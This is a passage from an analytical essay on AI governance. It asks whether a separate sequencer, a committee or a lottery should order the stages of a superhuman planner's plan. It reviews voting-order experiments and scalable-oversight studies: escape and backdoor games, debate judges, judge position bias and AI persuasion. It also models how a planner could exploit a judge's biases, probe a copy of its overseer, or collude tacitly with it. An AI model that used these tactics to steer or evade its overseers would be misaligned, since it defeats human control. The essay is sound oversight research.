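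The published figures allow a rough estimate of the chairs' leverage. With open ballots and a random order, 1.75 of the three proposals passed on average, so each member's proposal had a 58% chance. When a chair put her own proposal first, she needed only one other vote, and the member whose proposal came second voted for hers 87% of the time. Her proposal's chance of passing was therefore between 87% and 100%, which makes her leverage between 0.29 and 0.42. The same calculation for secret ballots gives 0.16 to 0.35.

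Members whose proposals came last resisted when the chair put her own proposal first. With secret ballots, they supported the first proposal 48% of the time if it belonged to another ordinary member, but only 19% if it belonged to the chair. With open ballots the gap was smaller, 76% against 60%, presumably because the chair could see who had not supported her. This resistance was too weak to stop chairs from putting themselves first. Fischbacher and Schudy suggest that people may have resented the chairs less because the role was assigned by chance and the chair had to choose some order.

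The chair in this experiment resembles a biased sequencer, because she influenced the outcome by ordering proposals that somebody else had written. Reciprocity favours putting the change you want first, but a planner that wants to close the schools has to put that change after the tutors. Predicting the effect of an order therefore requires knowing which of these forces is stronger.

### Order and moral principles

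Experimenters who pay people for particular outcomes decide what those people want, so they cannot test whether order changes values. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, came closer to testing this. They gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders, and also asked participants whether they endorsed related general principles.

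One pair came from the trolley problem. In the first case, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, you can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. The doctrine of double effect holds, roughly, that it is worse to kill one person as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Someone who accepts it can approve of switching the boxcar but condemn pushing the person.

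People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two cases alike, mainly because the order changed their opinion of the switch more than their opinion of the push. The order affected philosophers as much as everyone else. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, some philosophers had argued that findings about untrained people did not apply to experts, and this study was one of the first to test that claim.

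The order also affected which principles people endorsed, but unevenly. Among philosophers, it influenced support for the principle of double effect and for a principle about moral luck, which concerns whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who happens to get home safely. It did not influence their support for a principle that distinguishes doing harm from allowing it. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern. In 2012 the researchers called the influence on philosophers' principles substantial, but they later described the results as tentative and highly dependent on context. The later description seems fairer, since the researchers had not predicted some of the effects.

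That reassessment appears in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), which also reports a larger follow-up with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering each case and were told to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the case. The order still affected judgments, and the effect was no smaller among people who had reflected, who claimed expertise on these issues, or who said their opinions had been stable beforehand. So asking a committee of ethicists to set the order, or warning voters to think carefully, might offer less protection than one would hope.

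But these studies measured opinions within a single questionnaire. They do not show that anyone still held the new view a week later, let alone lived differently because of it. Parents whose children have had AI tutors for five years have new habits and information, and perhaps friends who made the same choice. Their change of mind could last much longer than an answer to a trolley problem, and could be much more reasonable. Experiments on the order of hypothetical cases provide little evidence about either possibility.

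### A committee that schedules other committees' bills

The US House of Representatives has separated writing bills from scheduling them for more than a century. Specialised committees write most bills, and the Rules Committee arranges how the important ones reach the floor. For each of these, it normally drafts a special rule that sets the length of debate, which amendments members may offer, and often the order of those amendments. The House must adopt the rule by majority vote before it takes effect.

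For part of its history, the Rules Committee was an independent sequencer. From the late 1930s, southern Democrats on the committee often joined Republicans to hold back bills that the Democratic leadership wanted. The committee's control over when bills came up had become a way to block them entirely. Howard Smith of Virginia, who became chair in 1955, delayed civil rights bills, sometimes by leaving Washington so that the committee could not meet.

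The House responded by reducing the committee's independence. In 1961 it voted by 217 to 212 to enlarge the committee from twelve members to fifteen, which gave the leadership a narrow majority. In the 1970s the Democrats let the Speaker nominate their members of the committee, and the majority party's leaders have largely controlled it since. Bills and the order of business still come from different committees, but the same party leads both. If a town split the planner from the sequencer, the sequencer could likewise obstruct proposals and then lose its independence. To prevent the obstruction, the town could set a deadline by which the sequencer must bring every approved proposal to a vote. The loss of independence is harder to prevent, because people frustrated by an obstructive sequencer have good reason to bring it under control.

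Political scientists disagree about how much power the arrangement gives the majority party. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Cox and McCubbins show that the House very rarely passes a bill that most members of the majority party oppose, and they attribute this to the party's ability to keep such bills off the floor. In *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991), Keith Krehbiel stresses that a majority of the whole House has to approve its procedures. On his account, the rules mostly serve members in the middle, and a party could succeed simply because its members agree with one another. Nobody can rerun a Congress with a random schedule, so the historical record does not settle how much of the party's success comes from controlling the agenda.

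The evidence about individuals is somewhat more direct. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler, who find that committee chairs in Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and Fouirnaies, who finds that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural authority. Donors evidently value this authority. But chairs can also draft and block bills, so these studies do not isolate the value of choosing an order.

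The Rules Committee has sometimes used order more openly. Under a "king of the hill" rule, members vote on several complete alternatives, and the last one to win a majority prevails, even if an earlier one won by more. For example, if three versions of a budget receive 260, 240 and 220 votes in that order, the third wins. Leaders could help their preferred version by putting it last. After 1995, Republican leaders favoured a "queen of the hill" rule, under which the version with the most votes wins. The first version in the example would win under this rule, whatever its position, if members voted the same way.

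This is attractive because it weakens a planner's control over the order without needing a neutral sequencer. It requires people to vote on every option before any takes effect, though. A town could use it to choose between three designs for smaller classes, but not to remove the effect that living with tutors has on a later vote about schools.

### Voting orders fixed by rule

European parliaments rely more on general rules. In *Parliamentary Floor Voting Procedures and Agenda Setting in Europe* (2000), Bjørn Erik Rasch finds that most of them use the successive procedure, which puts proposals to a vote one at a time. A smaller group, including the parliaments of Britain, Sweden and Finland, votes on proposals in pairs. Custom or standing orders guide the sequence, for instance by putting the most extreme proposal first.

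A rule like this leaves little room to favour one side when the proposals are five tax rates, but much more when they are five school reform plans that differ in several ways at once. Where members can overrule the order a presiding officer recommends, the majority has some protection against a partisan officer. The minority has less, because the majority can choose an order that suits itself.

In these parliaments, a predictable order also lets members prepare their votes, decide which amendments to submit, and know in advance what will follow a defeat. A planner could use the same information, and would probably use it better. A town could reduce this advantage by announcing the order only after the planner has submitted its final list, but early enough for voters to study it.

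### Putting reforms in order to build support

In the 1980s, economists debated the best order for economic reforms, largely because Latin American countries were opening up their economies. The question became more pressing when communist governments in eastern Europe collapsed and the new governments had to decide whether to free prices, sell state firms and rebuild the financial system all at once or in stages. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995), Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland model this choice, assuming that nobody knows how well the reforms will work and that undoing them is costly.

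The main advantage of going in stages is that people can turn back after seeing how the first reform works out. Suppose two reforms together will leave people 10 points better off if the economy responds well and 12 points worse off if it responds badly, with equal chances, and that nobody can undo the package once it is in place. People expect to lose one point, so they reject it. Now suppose that the first reform alone reveals how the economy responds. Trying it makes people one point worse off, and reversing it takes away another two. People continue if the response is good, for a total gain of 9, and turn back if it is bad, for a total loss of 3. They expect to gain 3 points, so they agree to begin.

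Introducing reforms in stages has led people to accept a plan they would otherwise refuse, and half the time they go on to support a second reform that they would have rejected as part of the package. Their values stay the same. They have only learned about the economy, and they learn more when the first reform is well chosen. Dewatripont and Roland also show that a good sequence can build support for later reforms, because success makes people want to continue and because some early reforms work properly only if later ones complete them.

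*Economic Reform and Dynamic Political Constraints* (1992), an earlier paper by the same authors, shows that a government that controls the agenda can sometimes win majority support for each step of a plan that leaves a majority worse off overall. It does this by dividing its opponents, so that different groups bear the losses at different times. A sequencer that checked only whether each stage was popular would miss the overall harm.

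The post-communist reforms of the 1990s suggest that reformers often could not predict whom an early reform would empower. Joel Hellman's *Winners Take All* (1998) compared post-communist countries and found that the main obstacle to further reform often came from the people who had gained most at the beginning. Bankers and managers who profited from half-reformed markets tried to keep them that way. Early reforms had created a constituency, as the theory suggested, but it wanted the process to stop. These governments presumably forecast less accurately than a superhuman planner would, so this is more evidence that the problem is hard for people than evidence of a limit that would bind the planner.

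### Climate policy

The climate policies economists tend to favour, such as a high price on carbon, are often politically impossible at first. In *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues argue that governments should therefore begin with measures that remove the obstacles to stricter ones, including high costs and opposition from powerful groups. They use Germany and California as examples.

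In Germany, guaranteed prices for renewable electricity helped lower the cost of solar panels and created firms and jobs that depended on the policy. Cheaper clean energy then made stricter targets less costly, and more people had an interest in defending them. The mechanism works mostly through prices and interests, so someone who supports a carbon price because she now works for a wind company may value the climate exactly as she did before.

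Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) looked for the same pattern across the G20 economies in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing Among the World's Largest Emitters*, and found that those with carbon prices had generally adopted other climate policies first. The early policies may have built support for carbon pricing. But a country whose voters care more about the climate is likely to adopt both kinds of policy, starting with the easier one, even if the first does nothing to help the second. The claim that the order caused the later support is therefore an inference, though the fall in the cost of solar power makes it plausible.

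Stockholm gives a clearer view of opinion before and after people had lived with a change. The city introduced a congestion charge for cars as a trial in January 2006, when most residents opposed it. The trial ended in July, and in September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring the charge back. The charge would probably have lost if the referendum had come before the trial. Many residents may have corrected a mistaken forecast after seeing traffic fall, but some may have come to accept the charge because it had become familiar. The result is consistent with both explanations, and the difference matters for a planner that designs changes to people's values. Most people would consider correcting mistaken forecasts a good reason to hold trials, but they might be uneasy about acceptance that comes from familiarity.

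### How far human cases carry over

A superhuman planner might do much better than any of these people. Levine and Plott had to predict how a few dozen acquaintances would vote on aircraft, and the reformers of the 1990s were guessing about whole economies. A planner could consider many more orders, predict responses further ahead, and design the changes to suit the order it wanted. The laboratory committees also had fixed preferences, so the experiments did not test the mechanism that makes the tutors dangerous. The human record therefore probably understates the risk.

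In other respects, this evidence may exaggerate the power of ordering. Students who meet once for an hour have little at stake and no chance to organise, while parents who suspect a plan to close their schools can campaign, sue or elect somebody else. The historical cases are famous partly because the strategy worked, and people write little about agendas that made no difference. Chairs and party leaders usually control more than the order, so some of the influence attributed to scheduling comes from drafting and blocking proposals. Opinion ten years ahead may also depend on accidents that even a superhuman planner could not foresee, such as a scandal at a tutoring company.

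The planner's clearest advantage may be the chance to learn from repetition. A human government reforms its schools once in a generation, so it can hardly find out what another order would have done, but a planner that advised a thousand towns could compare them. If the planner chose the orders itself, outsiders would struggle to separate the effect of each order from the planner's reasons for choosing it. With a lottery, the towns that started with tutors would differ from the others only by chance, so anyone could measure how starting with tutors affected later votes on schools. The sequencer and the people in towns that had not yet begun would learn this as well as the planner.

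## Experiments in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones

Legislators are usually about as capable as the chairs who set their agendas, but a sequencer would rarely be as capable as a superhuman planner, and dividing an AI system into parts may not help much with that. One objection along these lines, which davidad attributes to "Nate" under his draft, comes from Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares expects that if you split a system into separate services, either none of them will be intelligent enough to matter, or one will be so intelligent that it poses the whole alignment problem by itself. He was replying to an "Imaginary Eric" and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

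Drexler himself replied under davidad's draft that his argument does not assume limited intelligence. He claims only that collusion among highly intelligent systems is fragile under conditions that are natural to set up. davidad, by contrast, accepts that one part of his design would hold the dangerous capability, and he relies on formal specifications and proofs to keep it directed at the right goal. (Drexler attributes Soares's own words to "GTP-Nate", apparently mistaking them for a joke reply that GPT-3.5 wrote in Soares's style and davidad also posted.)

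Having a separate sequencer choose the order of changes leaves the planner as capable as before, so Soares's dilemma applies mainly to the sequencer. A sequencer weak enough to trust may be too weak to notice a harmful order, but people would have to trust a stronger one as they would have had to trust the planner. Experiments so far mostly concern how much a weak overseer can do.

### Four oversight games

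In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. These ratings work like those in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. They then rated each model as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game, and estimated how these ratings rise with general ability.

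| Game | The stronger side | The weaker side | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminates villagers in secret | Villagers discuss and vote on whom to expel | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters defend opposite answers | A judge picks the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a working program | A reader decides whether the program has one | 10.0% |
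| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | A monitor tries to stop it over five simulated months | 9.4% |

Debate's figure of 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is hardly better than no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins.

These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, with as many links as work best. The chain can have just one link, so by the same estimates a weak sequencer that oversees a much stronger planner directly would do no better. Engels and colleagues extrapolated the results for a 400-point gap from their fitted lines, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. All of the models date from early 2025 or before.

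Backdoor Code is probably the closest of the four games to a sequencer's work, since a planner can hide an unnecessary prerequisite in a plan much as a programmer can hide a fault in code. Houdinis gained more from general ability in this game than Guards did. But stronger Houdinis won more often only because more of their hidden faults worked, and the working faults were no harder to spot. If planners are similar, a stronger one would find more ways to make tutors come first but wouldn't hide them any better. That is only mildly comforting, because the faults were simple and often obvious to people.

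Engels and colleagues also point out that oversight may have to succeed many times. If a single failure is permanent, a sequencer that catches 95% of harmful proposals has only a 60% chance of getting through ten of them without a failure.

### Weak judges of debate

A sequencer that takes input from two planners is in much the same position as the judge of a debate. Researchers have tested such judges since 2022, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed results. At first, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate did help in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer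 alone. A planner also has information that the sequencer lacks, but it cannot prove a forecast by quoting a passage.

Hearing from one adviser alone looks worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In those experiments, judges agreed with stronger advisers more often and became less accurate as a result.

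In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge whether stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles were correct. The stronger model always defended its answer, and in one of the two conditions a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It also shows in what share of its correct verdicts the judge worked something out for itself.

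| Judge, and stronger model | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.5-122B (code) | 7.3 to 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro (puzzles) | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 (puzzles) | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B (code) | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

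In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge largely stopped checking once it had a critic. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern counts against using very weak sequencers. Of the three judges on programming problems, only the one that could solve the most problems by itself benefited from a critic.

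Where debate helped, almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit. This is a little surprising because theorists of expert advice have shown that rebuttals can bring out more of the truth, though their models assume that decision makers reason perfectly. In practice, a sequencer might do about as well with one independent critique as with a long argument between planners.

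Carro and colleagues tested people as well as AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing a single adviser did not improve it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. These models already answered most questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than people's.

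Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of human judges from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. When several similar AI judges discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. In panels of different models, minorities with the wrong answer gave in more often. This is a reason to build a panel of sequencers from different models rather than from copies of one.

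Two advisers could also work together to settle their disagreement step by step instead of arguing in front of the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares this with debate for one pair of advisers. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with cooperation, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak sequencer might therefore do better with planners that give it an agreed answer. But it would then have to assume that the planners won't agree on something that suits them both, which seems unsafe if either is biased.

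### Where a stage appears in the list

A planner can influence some AI judges without any argument, because many of them favour an option based on where it appears. *BayesJudge* (2026) describes a test in which three models compared pairs of summaries twice, with the order swapped the second time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position both times in 795 comparisons, and in 794 of them it chose the second position. GPT-4o-mini did this in 300 comparisons and favoured the second position in 273 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash did it in only 106 and favoured the second position in 68.

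The bias depends on the model and the task. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds it even when judges score one answer at a time, because some favour the first score in the list of possible scores and others the last. *DIAL* (2026) notes that the bias also varies with how hard the comparison is, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that it is largest when the options are close in quality. This would benefit a planner, because a sequencer is most likely to need help with stages that look equally good.

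Suppose that a sequencer refuses to start with closing the schools and has no preference between starting with tutors and starting with smaller classes. If it picks the option listed second 80% of the time, the planner lists tutors second, so tutors come first and the schools close with probability 0.8. The planner has raised this probability from the 0.5 expected under a random listing order without making any claim about either stage.

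This particular bias is fairly easy to fix. The sequencer can compare each pair of stages twice, swapping their positions, and choose at random if the answer changes. For ten stages, that takes 90 questions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* also finds that a few random reorderings are enough to reduce the error for most models.

A sequencer that ranks the whole list at once is harder to correct. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) found that shuffling the input to models that rank items for recommender systems could change both which of two items a model preferred and the final ranking. Neither more equal exposure across positions nor more relevant recommendations necessarily made the rankings consistent. So a sequencer could give good advice on average and still put tutors first or last depending on how the planner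 ordered the list. If its preferences between pairs are also circular, whoever chooses which pairs it compares first has much the same power as a committee's agenda setter.

Shuffling the options does not correct biases towards how they are described. Some judges prefer longer text, so a planner could favour tutors by writing two pages about them and half a page about smaller classes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains why this problem differs from position bias. Swapping positions separates the effect of position from the quality of the options, but an option keeps its length wherever it appears. Comparisons between options therefore cannot separate a judge's preference for length from its preference for quality, and a statistical correction mostly reflects its designer's assumptions. A town could ask someone other than the planner to describe every stage in the same number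 of words. That person would have some of the planner's influence, but the job would require less knowledge than the planner has.

### Persuading a human sequencer

Replacing the AI sequencer with people avoids these quirks, but people can be persuaded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted in June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, AI systems moved ratings by about 14 points, while elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours, moved them by 8.

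The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap closed when the AI was forced to write replies of about 50 words at human speed. It was then only as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A committee could therefore limit how much and how fast the planner writes. This would probably help, but the committee would still be talking to something as persuasive as the best human debaters in the study.

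Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's impression that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had actually made up. A committee that relied on its sense of being misled would have little protection against false claims.

A modest advantage in persuading individuals can become a large advantage in persuading a majority. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person. A committee of nine might unanimously oppose starting with tutors. If each member switched independently with probability 0.48, a majority would switch 45% of the time. With a probability of 0.3, which is within the range for human persuaders, a majority would switch 10% of the time. Real committee members talk to one another, which could increase or reduce the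 AI's advantage.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less for a sequencer than for a voter, because a committee that puts tutors first has started the plan even if it has second thoughts months later. When nothing is urgent, the committee could require the planner to finish making its case several months before the decision.

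These participants were taking a paid online survey, had little at stake, and heard only one side. A committee with its own staff and an opposing adviser should do better. But none of the AI systems in the study was superhuman in the way the planner is, so the results may understate what a committee would face.

### Tasks with an answer key

Researchers could measure success in most of these experiments because they knew the right answer. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a puzzle has one correct grid. The tasks were also short, and even the five months in Wargames passed within a simulated story. Researchers have no right answer against which to check how tutors affect what parents value. That effect takes years to appear, and by then the parents who would have to judge whether the change was good have changed too.

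This makes it hard to know how well a given sequencer would do. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing beforehand whether a critic is better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and whether the judge checks what the critic tells it. For a sequencer, the test would need a set of past plans whose effects on values people already know and agree on. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up is a little closer to such a test, since it shows which opinions lasted for ten months, but it concerns conversations rather than new ways of living.

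A weak sequencer would probably do even worse with values than with code where it relies on checking things for itself, as the successful judges did. But the planner's lead in forecasting opinion could be much smaller than its lead in other tasks, because it too would lack known outcomes to learn from. A system can become superhuman at programming by practising on millions of problems with known solutions, but there is no comparable set of towns that adopted tutors and then voted on their schools.

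### How each version copes with a capability gap

The table gives a rough comparison of the versions by applying success rates from the experiments to the school example, where a planner aiming to close the school needs tutors to come first. The rates come from quite different tasks, so the results show how the versions depend on skill and are not forecasts.

| Who sets the order | Assumption | Chance that the schools close |
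|---|---|---|
| The planner | It wants closure | 100% |
| A weaker AI that corrects the planner's order | It spots the danger 10% of the time, as in Backdoor Code | 90% |
| A weaker AI that can only rule out orders before a lottery | The same | 30% |
| A committee of nine | The planner wins it over 45% of the time | 45% |
| A person who hears two planners debate | They judge correctly 57.6% of the time | 42% |
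| A lottery | None | 33% |
| A rule that puts closure last, with lots for the rest | None | 50% |

The weaker AI does badly if it starts from the planner's order and changes it only when it sees a problem. In this example, it would have to spot the danger more than two thirds of the time to beat a lottery. That threshold equals the planner's leverage, as it always does when people's responses are fully predictable. So where the planner would gain most from controlling the order, a sequencer that corrects the planner's proposal has to be almost perfect to do better than a lottery.

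The same weak AI is useful if a lottery chooses the order and the AI only rules out orders it recognises as dangerous. If it misses the danger, people are no worse off than with a lottery alone. The planner could still persuade the AI that starting with smaller classes is dangerous. If the AI rules out those orders instead, the chance of closure rises to 50%. The arrangement is still better than a lottery alone as long as the planner fools the AI less than twice as often as the AI catches the planner.

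A weak sequencer may also be predictable. If the planner can run a copy of the sequencer, or a model that behaves much like it, the planner can test descriptions privately and submit one that works. If only 5% of honest descriptions lead the sequencer to put tutors first, a planner that tries fifty has a 92% chance of finding one, much as a sender in the theory of persuasion can repeat a study until it gets the result it wants. Training can also teach the planner which descriptions work, without any private search. In an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit it. It would be prudent to keep the sequencer's design secret and to leave the sequencer out of the planner's training.

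A sequencer as capable as the planner should be harder to fool and to predict, and might well foresee how tutors would affect people's opinion of schools. But the other half of Soares's dilemma then applies, because people who cannot follow the sequencer's reasoning may be unable to tell whether its goal is to keep the schools open or to close them.

Using a lottery or a fixed rule to choose the order leaves nobody to persuade, but it provides no way to recognise a harmful order. In this example, the rule in the last row of the table makes closure more likely than a lottery does, even though leaving the change that is hardest to reverse until the end seems cautious. The rule removes the orders in which people vote on closure while they still dislike it. The safety of a rule like this depends on how people's views will change, which somebody has to forecast before choosing the rule.

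Limiting how many orders a capable sequencer may rule out would make its motives matter less. Suppose it can strike out two of the six orders before the draw. If it wants to prevent closure, it strikes out the two that begin with tutors, and the schools stay open. If it secretly wants closure, it can raise the chance from 33% to at most 50%. A sequencer that wants smaller classes can get them 75% of the time, rather than every time as it could without the limit. The right limit is easy to find with three changes because someone can write out all six outcomes. With ten changes, nobody would know how many of the 3.6 million orders are dangerous, so the town would have to guess how much power an honest sequencer needs.

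## Collusion and shared errors between planner and sequencer

A sequencer that can predict how tutors will change parents' opinions may also be able to work out what it could gain by colluding with the planner. Keeping the two systems apart can make collusion harder, but it doesn't correct a mistake that both already learned in training.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that developers can readily avoid collusion among highly capable AI systems that answer questions. He repeats the argument in his newsletter, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He was responding to a common belief that superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one, in which case it would be pointless to have one check another. He lists conditions that make collusion easier and their opposites:

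| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| There are few actors | There are many |
| It works even if some refuse to join | It fails unless everyone joins |
| The actors have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Any two of them can communicate freely | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each decides once and sees little |
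| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack that knowledge |

Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to prefer the right-hand column anyway. He expects them to separate proposers from critics, as in an open agency, and to limit connections between components to avoid unwanted dependencies. He also expects that, for stable results, they will apply a fixed model to one problem after another, so that it has no memory of earlier problems and treats each as a single decision.

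Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2022 that it is hubris to expect people to stop twenty much smarter systems from cooperating when all of them would do better by cooperating than by turning on one another. The systems would not need similar goals. Each could work out how the others were likely to reason, then cooperate with those that would probably cooperate in return. People would have no part in the bargain because they can't predict the systems in this way.

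Drexler answered that an example of a design that fails does not refute his claim, which is only that some designs prevent collusion. He quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano's observation that worries about collusion led people to dismiss many promising approaches, and said that dismissing them calls for something like a theorem. He had also considered a worst case in which isolated systems infer that others like them exist. He thought they would also infer that some of the others had different knowledge and adversarial roles, and would conclude that collusion was risky or infeasible.

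Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof, and agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would fail to cooperate. He doubted that developers could find such a set with present training methods, which produce networks nobody can read. He could believe that weaker systems might not cooperate, but asked what those systems could do to protect people from stronger ones. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could still excel at bounded tasks such as engineering design and strategic planning.

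Drexler seems right about the logic, but a town choosing a sequencer can't conclude that its own design is safe just because some safe design exists. One commenter on Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* similarly said that collusion is not guaranteed but not ruled out either.

Yudkowsky also objected that systems that watch one another for deception have to think about minds and deception. He would prefer an AI that works on a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to reason about minds at all. A planner of social change can't work this way, because its job requires thinking about people. But the objection counts in favour of sequencers that don't reason about anybody, such as a lottery.

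davidad's position lies between the two, because he accepts Drexler's case for large ensembles but sides with Yudkowsky about unconstrained two-player games, such as AI debate. It appears under his draft in an answer to the question "What about collusion?", which is very probably his own, since he had announced that he would fill the comments with such answers. In the same comment, davidad describes a partial safeguard, which is to use AI only where it affects how fast a program finds an answer and not whether the answer is correct. An AI could suggest orders, for example, while an ordinary program checks each one against the stated prerequisites. A colluding AI could waste the program's time but could not get an invalid order past it. Unfortunately, the program would have no way to check how living with tutors changes opinion.

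### One planner and one sequencer

A planner with a single sequencer meets most of the conditions that make collusion easier. There are only two systems, the fewest that can collude, and how similar they are depends on their training. A town can cut every other connection between them, but the planner still has to send its plan, which is a long message if it describes ten social changes, and the sequencer in effect replies through the order it chooses. Drexler himself warns that people may not be able to interpret what systems tell one another even in human language, although he thinks plans are easier to understand than most exchanges because they have to name concrete actions.

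The decisions also repeat, since people vote on one stage after another, and everyone can see the results. If the town publishes its procedures, as it probably should, both systems will have all this information.

Despite these disadvantages, the town has one large advantage, which is that the planner cannot put tutors first by itself. A single refusal by the sequencer breaks the scheme. The sequencer would need a reason to refuse, and one might expect a sequencer with different tastes to have one.

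Suppose the planner likes closure best, then tutors with open schools, then smaller classes, and the sequencer has the reverse ranking. Each system scores 3 for its favourite result, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the worst. The planner can leave smaller classes off the list, and the sequencer can put closure first in the order, while parents still reject it.

In a single town, the planner leaves smaller classes off its list because the sequencer would put them first. The sequencer then puts closure first, parents reject it, and they end up with tutors and open schools. Each system scores 1. This is the best result parents could get, according to the invented scores used earlier for their starting values.

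Now suppose that the same pair serves a long series of towns. They can take turns, with closure in one town and smaller classes in the next, so each averages 1.5 instead of 1. A system that is due to give way can gain a point by breaking the deal, but the other will then stop cooperating, and both will score 1 in every later town. Let δ be the chance that another town follows the present one. For the system that is due to give way,

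value of keeping the deal = 3δ + 3δ³ + 3δ⁵ + … = 3δ/(1 − δ²)

value of breaking it = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

Keeping the deal is at least as good as breaking it whenever δ is 1/2 or more. Two systems with opposite rankings can therefore sustain a deal in which no town gets the result its parents would at first have liked best.

The planner and sequencer need no secret messages to collude. The planner includes smaller classes or leaves them out, and the sequencer sees which. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports something similar in simulated markets. Simple pricing programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, and kept prices high by punishing rivals that undercut them.

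Yudkowsky conceded that two systems with exactly opposite goals might fail to cooperate, though he doubted that developers could produce such a pair. If the sequencer's only goal is to keep schools open and the planner's only goal is to close them, one side's gain is always the other's loss, and they have nothing to trade. But they could bargain if there were a middle result that both found mediocre, or if they shared another interest, such as not being replaced.

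A town could try to remove the repetition. In theory, if both systems know which town is last, neither has a reason to give way there, so neither has a reason to give way in the town before, and so on back to the first. But the students in Fischbacher and Schudy's voting experiment traded favours even though they knew which vote was the last.

The town could also use a new sequencer for each decision, which is close to Drexler's idea of fixed models without memory. The new sequencer still needs to know what parents have already lived with, so the town cannot withhold the whole history. It also has to be a different model, because a copy of the old sequencer might well reason its way to the same deal. Drexler accepts that copies of a model will give identical and possibly deceptive answers to the same input, and advises designers to treat several copies as one source of information for some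 purposes.

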